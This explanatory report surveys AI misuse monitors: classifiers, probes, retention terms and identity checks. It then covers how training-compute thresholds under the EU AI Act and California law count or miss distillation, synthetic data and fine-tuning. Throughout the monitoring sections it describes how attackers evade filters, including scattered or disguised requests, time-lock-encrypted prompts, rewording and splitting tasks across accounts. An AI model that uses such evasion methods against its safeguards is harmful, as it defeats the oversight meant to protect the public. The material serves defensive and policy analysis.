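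A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in that design. Attackers got past the prompt classifier by scattering a harmful request through harmless material. They got past the answer classifier by having the model reply in disguised terms, some of which made sense only when read with the prompt.

The Anthropic researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then the answer, a batch of tokens at a time, with the prompt in view. This took 50% more computation than the old pair because a larger model read the answers. The researchers more than offset the increase with a cascade, in which a first stage that uses little computation checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. A false alarm in the first stage wastes some computation but blocks nobody, so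 the developer can make that stage very sensitive.

Anthropic tested each version by paying people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. The testers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

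| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe (described below) | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The counts are small, so even if the exchange classifier were no better than the old pair, there would be about a one-in-five chance of testers finding two or fewer vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts. The combined results for the three newer systems are firmer evidence of improvement, because testers found 8 vulnerabilities, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. The comparison is imperfect because the systems guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between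 rounds.

Paid testers also don't represent the most capable attackers. None of them found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and substantial effort. For the last system in the table, about 1,700 hours of testing produced no attack that made the model answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

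### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a very small classifier that takes the guarded model's own activations as its input. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights uses about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion operations for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

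In their final system, a probe covers all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to an exchange classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Pairing a probe with a classifier worked better than pairing two classifiers, apparently because the probe's mistakes overlap less with the classifier's.

Probes might also work better on odd formats. To answer a disguised request, the model has to work out what it means, and that meaning may show in its activations. In the previous section's experiments on rare languages, activations often separated harmful from harmless prompts even when the models seldom refused, which suggests the same.

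But probes have format weaknesses too. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of monitor, probes and prompted language models, on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard for any monitor to judge because those from attackers and defenders look alike. All figures are percentages, and the "very long" prompts were hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

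| Monitor | Missed: short attacks | Missed: very long prompts | Missed: several turns | Missed: known jailbreaks | Missed: attacks reworded by a model | False alarms: ordinary short prompts | False alarms: harmless security requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 0.3 | 14.1 |
| Averaging probe | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 1.1 | 11.4 |
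| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 0.3 | 10.1 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 0.6 | 7.0 |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 0.7 | 6.7 |

The averaging probe shows how badly a change of length alone can hurt. Its score is

(1/n) × Σ w·x_j

where n is the number of tokens, x_j is the model's activation at token j, and w is a set of learned weights. A harmful passage of 50 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 makes up only one part in 18,000 of the average, so the probe missed nearly every such attack. The rolling-window probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest, so the surrounding text no longer dilutes the signal. But a longer text also offers more chances for an accidental high score. One design that relied on maximum scores missed none of the long attacks and flagged 82%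 of the harmless long prompts.

Training on long prompts also fixed the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. No design fixed every problem. The rolling-window probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, still missed a quarter of the attacks that built up over several turns and over 40% of those that another model had reworded. The researchers say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. They studied only prompts, so these figures don't show what an answer monitor would have caught afterwards.

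Even the low false-alarm rates matter when misuse is rare. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack (an invented figure). Out of a million prompts, the rolling-window probe would catch about 91 of the 100 short attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms. A developer can't block all of those harmless prompts, which is the practical reason for a second stage. When Kramár and colleagues passed the least certain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, although the error bars were wide.

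### What a developer can see on each access route

Every monitor needs to read the traffic as it passes, and some also need the text to be kept for comparison with later activity. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms in force in autumn 2026 treated these two requirements separately.

Developers have the most access to prompts and answers in their consumer apps. Anthropic already keeps those from its Free, Pro and Max plans, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Zero data retention, a contract under which the developer doesn't store the customer's text, never applied to OpenAI's consumer plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Staff may also read some of this material for reasons unrelated to misuse. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, citing an investigation by 404 Media, reports that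 OpenAI contractors read anonymised excerpts of ChatGPT conversations to improve the model's answers, under a setting that is on by default.

OpenAI logs all API use by default and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. The logs may contain prompts and answers, and customers need prior approval to have that content left out. Anthropic has a stricter rule for its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Its *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days' retention on every platform that offers them, with limited exceptions. Earlier models stay under existing contracts.

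When a customer uses a Fable model through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stays in that provider's cloud, according to Anthropic. The retention rule applies to the model, so a customer can't avoid it just by buying from a reseller.

Developers can still run some checks under zero-retention contracts, even though they don't keep the text of prompts and answers. Anthropic still runs real-time classifiers on all traffic and keeps the results. OpenAI's existing monitors for such customers check each interaction separately (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Without the stored text, a developer can count an account's past flags, but it can't reread an unflagged message when a later message makes the earlier one look suspicious.

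A developer that offers fine-tuning can inspect both the training file and the requests later sent to the tuned model. Inspecting the file isn't enough, because training on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Fine-tuning may also shift the activations that a probe relies on, so the developer would have to retest the probe on the tuned model.

| Route | What the developer's monitors can read as it passes | What remains for later comparison |
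|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Prompts and answers | Stored conversations |
| API, standard terms | Prompts and answers | OpenAI: logs for up to 30 days. Anthropic's most capable models: at least 30 days |
| Cloud reseller (Anthropic's most capable models) | Prompts and answers | Text for 30 days, in the cloud provider's systems on Bedrock and Google Cloud |
| Zero-retention contract | Prompts and answers, one interaction at a time | Classifier results (Anthropic) |
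| Fine-tuning service | Training file, later prompts and answers | Depends on the terms for the API |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Nothing |

### Why overall recall misleads once misusers choose their route

Recall is the share of misuse that a monitor catches. In an invented example, three routes carry 70%, 25% and 5% of all misuse, and the monitors on them have a recall of 95%, 90% and 0%. The third route could be downloaded weights. Overall recall is

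0.70 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.89

so the monitors catch 89% of misuse. Like the weighted average over formats in the first section, this figure stops holding once misusers choose. The next table shows what happens when some of the people on the monitored routes move to the third, in equal proportion from both.

| Misusers who move to the third route | Share of misuse on that route | Overall recall | Recall on the monitored routes |
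|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 89% | 93.7% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 80.1% | 93.7% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 44.5% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | No cases left |

The developer can estimate only the last column, because it has no record of misuse on the third route. That figure stays the same while overall recall halves. Detected cases fall from 890 to 445 per 1,000, which the developer could easily mistake for a decline in misuse. Better monitoring of the first route wouldn't help much. Raising its recall from 95% to 99% would lift overall recall to 91.8% before any misusers switch routes, but it wouldn't stop a determined misuser from switching to the third.

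A model with downloadable weights may be less capable than the one behind the API, in which case users who switch to it can continue only the misuse it can support. The 0% figure is therefore the right worst case for tasks that the open model can do. For harder tasks, the developer should look at the route with the weakest monitoring that still offers its strongest model, which may be a zero-retention contract.

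### Requests that look harmless one at a time

A misuser can also stay on a monitored route and split a harmful task into parts. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that the parts are often permissible on their own. A person who knows how they fit together can request each one in a separate conversation, where a monitor that judges single messages has no grounds to flag it. The paper accepts that the need for this knowledge limits the attack. Someone who can already assemble everything may gain little from the model.

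A hypothetical example shows how linking requests helps detect misuse. Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser, and that each of 20 requests is 1.5 times as likely to come from a misuser as from an ordinary customer. One request raises the probability of misuse from 0.01% to 0.015%, far too little to act on. If the requests are independent, all 20 multiply the odds by 1.5^20, or about 3,300, and raise the probability to about 25%, enough to justify a closer look. If the person spreads the requests evenly over four accounts, the probability for each account rises to only about 0.08%. Using four providers has the same effect, but then no single provider could link the accounts, even if it kept all its records.

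Repeated attempts are easier to detect. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a monitor, someone who tries 200 variations has an 87% chance of getting at least one through, but their account will also have about 198 blocked requests. Anthropic cites such repetition as one reason for its 30-day rule, along with espionage and extortion campaigns that become visible only across many requests.

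Customers objected to the policy. Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let another company hold their data. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company had acknowledged the policy would be unpopular and posed "real risks to our business success". Both developers have since built systems that look for patterns over time without showing the text to their own staff.

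Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta on 23 November 2026. The customer stores 30 days of prompts and answers in its own cloud account and holds the encryption keys. Metz reports that the cloud service occasionally runs Anthropic's software to scan this store for 15 minutes. If a scan finds something, the customer gets an alert with details about the transcript data. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't access the data. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) adds that the arrangement covers requests through Anthropic's main messaging interface. It doesn't automatically cover data that other features store, such as uploaded files, batch results and sessions of hosted agents.

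OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is similar. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer has, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) reports that OpenAI began introducing the system in September, but that only a small group of businesses had it by late November. The article also reports a closed test of a second system, Private Inference, which processes requests in isolated hardware to hide them from OpenAI during computation too. With Private Inference, any monitor that reads the text would have to run inside the isolated hardware.

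These designs intrude less on privacy by having the customer make the human judgements. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, flags go to the customer's own staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. This suits a bank with a rogue employee or a stolen password, but works much less well when the customer itself is the misuser, because the developer then has an alert and no text to check it against. False alarms are also harder to settle, since the developer sees the evidence only if the customer chooses to share it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads this work at OpenAI, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

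Neither company's announcement gives an error rate for its linked monitoring, so it can't be compared with the figures for classifiers and probes. The announcements also don't mention linking activity on the company's own service with activity at a rival provider.

### Checking who the user is

An identity check does not depend on a request's content, so rewording, translating or splitting the request does not affect it. Anthropic uses one to limit Mythos to approved partners. Fable, which has the same underlying model, is generally available with additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI and Anthropic also require approval for zero-retention contracts, which gives them some control over who uses the forms of access where they retain the least data.

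An identity check fails if the person using the account isn't the approved customer. Anthropic reports that some attempted misuse involved stolen or misappropriated credentials of business customers, and that such misuse is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Identity checks therefore need to be combined with account monitoring. They also can't stop people who run downloaded weights, who don't need an account with the developer.

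### Limits on any filter

Some researchers argue that filters around a model can't be made reliable even in principle. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about prompt filters that run much faster than the model they guard. This assumption is realistic because a filter as powerful as the model would cost as much to run, and someone would have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

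The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set and slow to solve. The standard example is

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes p and q, r is a random number, and t is a large number chosen in advance. Anyone who knows p and q can first reduce the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1) and finish quickly. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square r about t times in sequence, and extra computers don't help. An attacker can therefore encrypt a harmful request with the puzzle's solution and hide the result in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent prompt. The model has time for t squarings and recovers the request. The filter doesn't have time, and it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

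The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which is a common assumption in cryptography. It also requires a model that looks for such puzzles and follows the instructions inside. It therefore proves that some models defeat every fast prompt filter, but not that today's chatbots do. Ball and colleagues concede that the model is contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before somebody exploited them. They cite the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016.

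Two further results hold without the limit on the filter's speed. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or has a public key that the attacker can use, no filter that runs in polynomial time (roughly, any feasible amount of time) can tell the prompts apart. For answers, the researchers construct a case in which even a filter with more computing time than the model fails. They assume that the harm depends on a puzzle the filter can't solve, so the difficulty is in recognising harm at all. None of the prompt results applies to probes, because the results are for filters with no access to the model's internals.

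Glukhov and colleagues reach a more sweeping conclusion about answers, which is that a consistent filter must allow every text or none. For any forbidden text and any permitted one, some reversible code turns the first into the second. If the user may know how to undo that code, the permitted text carries the forbidden content, and the filter has to forbid it too. The argument assumes that the model can apply any code accurately and that the filter has no information about which codes the user can reverse.

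The researchers also invoke Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is forbidden. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

The argument about codes would require a filter to block any text that could be a coded message, a standard no deployed filter tries to meet. Classifiers instead estimate how likely a text is to be one. An exchange classifier also has the prompt, which may contain the instructions for the code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't apply to methods that use both sides of the conversation, though they expect such methods to remain vulnerable to requests split into harmless parts. They advise treating misuse as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring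 that reduce the risk without eliminating it.

On that view, a filter does its job if it makes misuse difficult enough. Cunningham and colleagues have some evidence that a filter can do this. They tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with two disguises of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get a worse answer. The difference between the two disguises also worries the researchers, because it suggests that somebody could find one that lowers accuracy less.

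Finding a universal jailbreak also takes time. Testers needed an average of 27 hours to find each of the four that got answers to all eight questions under the old pair of classifiers, and 100 hours to find the only one that did so under the exchange classifier. But once a universal jailbreak circulates, other people can use it with almost no effort until the developer notices it and updates the monitor.

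## What training-compute accounting counts and leaves out

Unlike refusals and monitors, which restrain a model's users, a compute threshold applies to its developers. It relies on their own records of a training run that lasts months and uses thousands of chips. Two developers with equally capable models can honestly report very different totals if one of them does part of the work where the rules don't count it. Splitting a run into pieces or reporting a false total is a separate problem.

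### Two ways to count

The parameter method starts from the design of the model. Running one token through a model takes about two operations for each parameter (another word for a weight), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open model with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues get about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens:

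6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's. A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra computation for long texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its subnetworks, N includes only the parameters active for that token, so a very large model can have a modest compute count.

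The hardware method starts from the machines:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation (an assumed figure), they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the 67 days, but not the utilisation, could only estimate that the total was between 1.9 × 10^25 and 5.7 × 10^25. That estimate would be enough to tell whether this model is above or below the threshold in each of the two laws, but it would not be enough for a model close to a threshold.

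Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite an earlier analysis in which the methods differed by a factor of two at most. They want developers to report both figures and regulators to use the geometric mean, √(a × b). However, the study's annex recommends the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is slightly lower. For a model with estimates of 0.72 × 10^25 and 1.44 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 0.96 × 10^25. The model would therefore exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 only if the regulator used the geometric mean.

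The study favors the hardware count as the main method. It is simple, works for any training technique, and reveals less about a model's architecture and data, which companies guard closely. Companies that rent out the chips could also help check the count. But it can't show which activity used the operations, so if the rules exclude some activity, the developer has to run that work on separate machines or use the parameter method instead. The hardware count also misses work done on other companies' machines, such as generating text that a developer buys from a rival's model through an API.

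The number format can also affect the count. Halving the precision of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, but models trained with the same FLOP total perform almost equally well at either precision, so the study counts every operation the same. One-bit designs such as BitNet are harder to handle because they replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for such a model, which would cut its count by a factor of 38. They derived that factor from energy use, which is a poor substitute for counting operations, so the exact number is not very reliable. SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations, while Article 51 of the AI Act mentions only floating-point ones and, read literally, would leave out training done in integer arithmetic.

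### Fine-tuning and reasoning training

The narrowest count covers only the training of the released model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, wrote in a joint article with Google DeepMind policy writers that pre-training (the main training run) made up 90–99% of all training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. At that time, a narrow count usually missed little. Developers have since moved much more of the work elsewhere.

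*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several techniques that save training compute and proposes a correction for each. The paper warns that its estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings.

Ordinary fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of pre-training. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama at the end of 2024, and no regulator could track them all. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore ignore fine-tuning until it exceeds 15% of the original compute, in one go or in instalments, and count it from there. They derive the cutoff from a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates compute to a model's prediction error. They take the error to fall in proportion to C^(−0.15) and to vary randomly by about 1%, so they need a drop of 2% to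 be confident of a real improvement. The required increase in compute is

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

The arithmetic holds if developers use the extra compute as they do in pre-training. Reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems at length, improves a model much more per operation. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believes OpenAI built by adding reasoning training to GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of hard science questions and 50% on difficult maths problems, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. Part of the gain came from letting the model think for longer. The added training probably took less than 10% of the pre-training compute, so it would not have counted under the 15% rule.

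A percentage cutoff may matter less as the training stages after pre-training grow. About 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 was used after pre-training. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing four- to fivefold a year. But even a count that includes all the compute for reasoning training understates what the model can do, because it gives each operation the same weight as one in pre-training.

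Badly worded rules can also leave out large amounts of fine-tuning. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered fine-tuning only if the starting model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. As Pistillo and Villalobos read it, a developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, added another 5 × 10^25 in fine-tuning, and stayed outside the bill's scope.

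### Distillation, reuse and expansion

In distillation, a student model learns to copy a teacher model's next-token probabilities, so most of the compute goes into training the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities while using 3% of the teacher's training compute. Large developers now commonly use distillation. Meta, for example, trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one called Behemoth.

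Merely running the teacher can take more compute than training the student. A teacher with ten times the student's N parameters uses about 2 × 10N = 20N operations to supply the probabilities for one token, while the student uses 6N to learn from them. A count of the student's training alone would record 6 of every 26 operations, and none of what it took to train the teacher. (A developer can store the probabilities and reuse them for several students, which spreads the cost.)

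Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation with two reinforcement learning techniques. In kickstarting, a new system learns from trained ones and may surpass them. In reincarnation, it builds on the training of earlier systems. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that these methods can cut the compute a developer needs by up to about a factor of ten, so they would lower the threshold tenfold for models made this way, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU.

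The evidence for a tenfold saving in compute is uneven. A kickstarted system matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnated systems needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match an earlier system, but only two to five times less to surpass it. The paper's one direct comparison of distilled language models shows a saving of 60%, or a factor of 2.5. Several of the other examples compare only the sizes of student and teacher, so a regulator can't use them to work out how much compute the student would have needed without the teacher. Ten is therefore a reasonable guess at the upper end but too high as a typical value.

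The other proposal doesn't depend on this number. It would cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. This rule seems more robust, but it works only if the regulator can find out about unreleased teachers.

Model expansion means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the larger model. The compute savings range from 20% to 76%, and the evidence here comes from direct comparisons with models trained from scratch. But the experiments mostly used small models from the era of BERT and GPT-2. The 76% came from an image model, and the same method saved 39% and 60% on two language models. Reducing the EU threshold by these percentages would put it anywhere between 2.4 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest 5 × 10^24, or 2 × 10^24 for a cautious regulator.

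### Synthetic data

Developers also train models on text that other models have written. For the small model phi-4, generating this text took compute equal to about 25% of the pre-training budget, according to Epoch AI, which calls this a relatively extreme case. Developers also use models to filter data, build practice tasks, and score answers during reinforcement learning. A count limited to the released model's own training leaves out all of this compute.

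The right figure is hard to determine because developers discard much of the text they generate. Suppose the model that generates the text and the model trained on it each have N parameters. Generating a token then takes about 2N operations, and training on it takes 6N. If the developer keeps every token, generating the data adds a third to the training compute. If the developer keeps one answer in 100 and the rejected answers count, each kept token takes 200N operations to generate, and the total is about 34 times the compute for training alone.

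Erben and colleagues give this problem as one reason for not counting reusable synthetic data at all. They also argue that a developer can use the same data to train any number of models, that an auditor can't easily tell which model wrote a text, and that a company generating its own data shouldn't look worse than one that buys it.

They do count the compute used to generate data that is useful only to the model being trained. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it, so leaving out the games would count only about one operation in 540. They treat reinforcement learning in language models the same way when a model's own answers shape its later training.

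### Compute spent on answering, and compute-equivalent gain

A developer can also train a smaller model and let it compute for longer on each request, for instance by producing many answers and keeping the best. Neither the AI Act's threshold nor California's counts this inference compute when it is used after training. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than would be efficient for a model of that size is equivalent to using about 100 times more training compute. Beyond that, general performance levels off, but performance in maths and programming keeps improving, and 100,000 to a million times more inference compute is equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

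The programming and maths figures come from fairly direct experiments. In one, ten times as many attempts improved results as much as five times the training compute. In another, 1,000 times the inference compute improved results more than 100 times the training compute did. But software can often check answers in these fields, which makes it easy to pick out a correct attempt. The general rate is less certain. It comes from a 2023 analysis that Villalobos co-wrote, before reasoning models became common.

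It is also unclear who should count inference compute. Anyone who has downloaded a model can run it for as long as they like, so the same weights would have a different total for every user. Erben and colleagues exclude inference by users from a threshold meant for developers, and count inference only when it is part of training. Pistillo and Villalobos add that the extra cost of every answer may make relying on more inference unattractive. That argument is good for a chat service with millions of users, but much weaker for somebody who needs only a few dangerous answers.

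Compute-equivalent gain, a measure that Davidson and colleagues proposed in 2023, puts such improvements on one scale. It expresses the benefit of a tool, a prompting method or some other enhancement as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. If P(C) is the score of a model trained with C operations, and an enhancement raises the score to P*, then

gain = C* / C, where P(C*) = P*

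Pistillo and Villalobos use a related measure called adjusted compute, the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance by training from scratch. A 60% saving from distillation makes adjusted compute 2.5 times the compute actually used, and the savings from expansion make it 1.25 to 4.2 times.

Giving a model tools can improve its performance without additional training, so its training-compute count stays the same. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's o3 performs much better with tools than without them, and that Anthropic turned Claude into a far more capable programming assistant, Claude Code, by connecting it to databases and other software.

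The gain is hard to write into law as a multiplier because its size depends heavily on the test. In an invented example, a model is trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a tool raises its score by five points on each of two benchmarks. On the first benchmark, every tenfold increase in training compute adds ten points, so the gain is 10^0.5, or about 3.2. On the second, a tenfold increase adds only two points, so the gain is 10^2.5, or about 316. Multiplying the training compute by the gain gives 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP on the first benchmark, just above the EU threshold, and 1.6 × 10^27 on the second, far above California's.

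Reasoning training comes close to this extreme. According to Epoch AI, spending o1's extra compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the scores, so the equivalent amount of pre-training is enormous or doesn't exist. Compute-equivalent gain can show that an enhancement matters and help compare enhancements on the same test, but a legal threshold needs a more stable number.

### Two proposals for a broader count

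Since no single multiplier works, the main alternative is to count more activities. Erben and colleagues call their approach "inclusion by default". A computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. This includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the compute used to run a teacher during distillation. Despite its name, the approach leaves out the teacher's own training, reusable synthetic data and abandoned runs.

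Developers would not have to itemise activities that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked. A model with a true total of just under 1.25 × 10^25 could therefore have an itemised total below the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues accept this margin because measurement methods are no more precise than that.

The researchers' rule for combined models could leave a larger gap. If a developer merges the weights of separately trained models, the researchers add up the models' compute and count any shared starting model once. If the models are combined in a mixture of experts, the researchers count only the largest. Ten models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each could therefore be combined into one model counted at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, plus any later training. The researchers recognise that somebody could hide compute this way, but they found no evidence of it and chose the simpler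 rule, which a regulator could later tighten.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting everything a developer spends on a project. This includes all the work that feeds into the final model, such as training a teacher model and preparing data, as well as abandoned runs that contributed nothing to the final weights. The paper gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training R1, V3's teacher model.

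Casper and colleagues also criticise the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an industry body of large developers, for letting companies leave out abandoned runs. Erben and colleagues built on that guidance and kept the exclusion, arguing that failed experiments advance the field in general more than they improve one model. Casper and colleagues reply that a developer who trains several versions and picks the best has used all of them to produce the final model.

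The table applies these rules to an invented project in which a developer trains a large teacher, keeps it in-house and releases a smaller student. It also includes Recital 111 of the AI Act, which explains what cumulative compute means in the Act. All figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU threshold is 10 and California's is 100.

| Activity | Compute used | Released model's training only | Erben and colleagues | Recital 111 | Casper and colleagues |
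|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the student | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running the teacher during distillation | 2 | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Generating reusable training text | 4 | – | – | 4 | 4 |
| Training the teacher | 40 | – | – | Unclear | 40 |
| Abandoned runs | 7 | – | – | Unclear | 7 |
| Total | 60 | 7 | 9 | 13 or more | 60 |

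The student is below the EU threshold under the first two rules and above it under the others, though its weights are the same. Training the teacher uses by far the most compute.

Casper and colleagues allow two exemptions of their own. The first is for models and data that other developers have released for free, because their compute is often impossible to trace and everybody already has access to them. A company that starts from Llama 3.1 405B would then count none of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train it. To stop developers from publishing a half-finished model and then resuming its training with the earlier compute exempt, regulators could still count a developer's own recent releases, for example those from the previous six months. The paper leaves open how to treat an open model that has already passed a threshold.

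The other exemption is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Without this exemption, a developer close to the threshold would have a reason to do less safety work. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety techniques often also improve capabilities, and the two effects are hard to separate. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and would require a written justification that auditors can check. The exemption probably makes little difference to the totals as long as refusal training takes only a small share of the compute.

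They also propose a separate threshold for spending. Generating text with a model costs less than hiring human writers but takes a lot of compute, while hiring writers takes none, so a developer can lower either total by raising the other. Spending is also easier to audit than compute when a developer buys answers from another company's model, because the invoice lists the price but not the number of operations.

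### The rules in force

The AI Act comes closer to a broad count than its threshold clause suggests. Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Recital 111 extends this to work done "prior to deployment" to make the model more capable, and its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but doesn't create duties by itself. The words "prior to deployment" also appear to leave out inference after release.

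The European Commission (2025) has since issued guidelines with an annex on training compute. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer who counts compute differently takes a risk.

The guidelines also seem to address part of the distillation gap. A law firm's summary, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), interprets them as including the original model's compute when a developer distils it into a smaller model or compresses it by quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision). This interpretation concerns whether the smaller model is a general-purpose model at all. If the same rule also applies to the 10^25 threshold, the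 teacher's 40 units in the table would count, and the student's total would be at least 53.

California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which closes the gap in the vetoed bill because a model can now pass 10^26 through fine-tuning alone. But those categories don't obviously cover training a separate teacher or generating synthetic data. This makes no difference in the invented project, where even the full total of 6 × 10^25 is below California's threshold of 10^26. If every figure were ten times larger, the teacher would be a frontier model, but the released student, at 7 × 10^25, would not. The state reviews the law's definitions every year and could change this.

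### Thresholds on companies instead of models

All of these rules require deciding which operations belong to which model. A threshold on companies would avoid the question by applying duties to any developer whose total compute or spending on AI development exceeds some level. It would no longer matter whether a company used its compute on the teacher, the student or a failed run. Epoch AI briefly suggests regulating organisations for this reason, and Casper and colleagues mention developers or families of related models as possible targets.

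Such a threshold would suit the hardware method, whose main weakness is that it can't distinguish one activity from another. A regulator could add up a company's chips and running time without asking what each job was for, though it would still have to separate compute used for development from compute used to serve customers.

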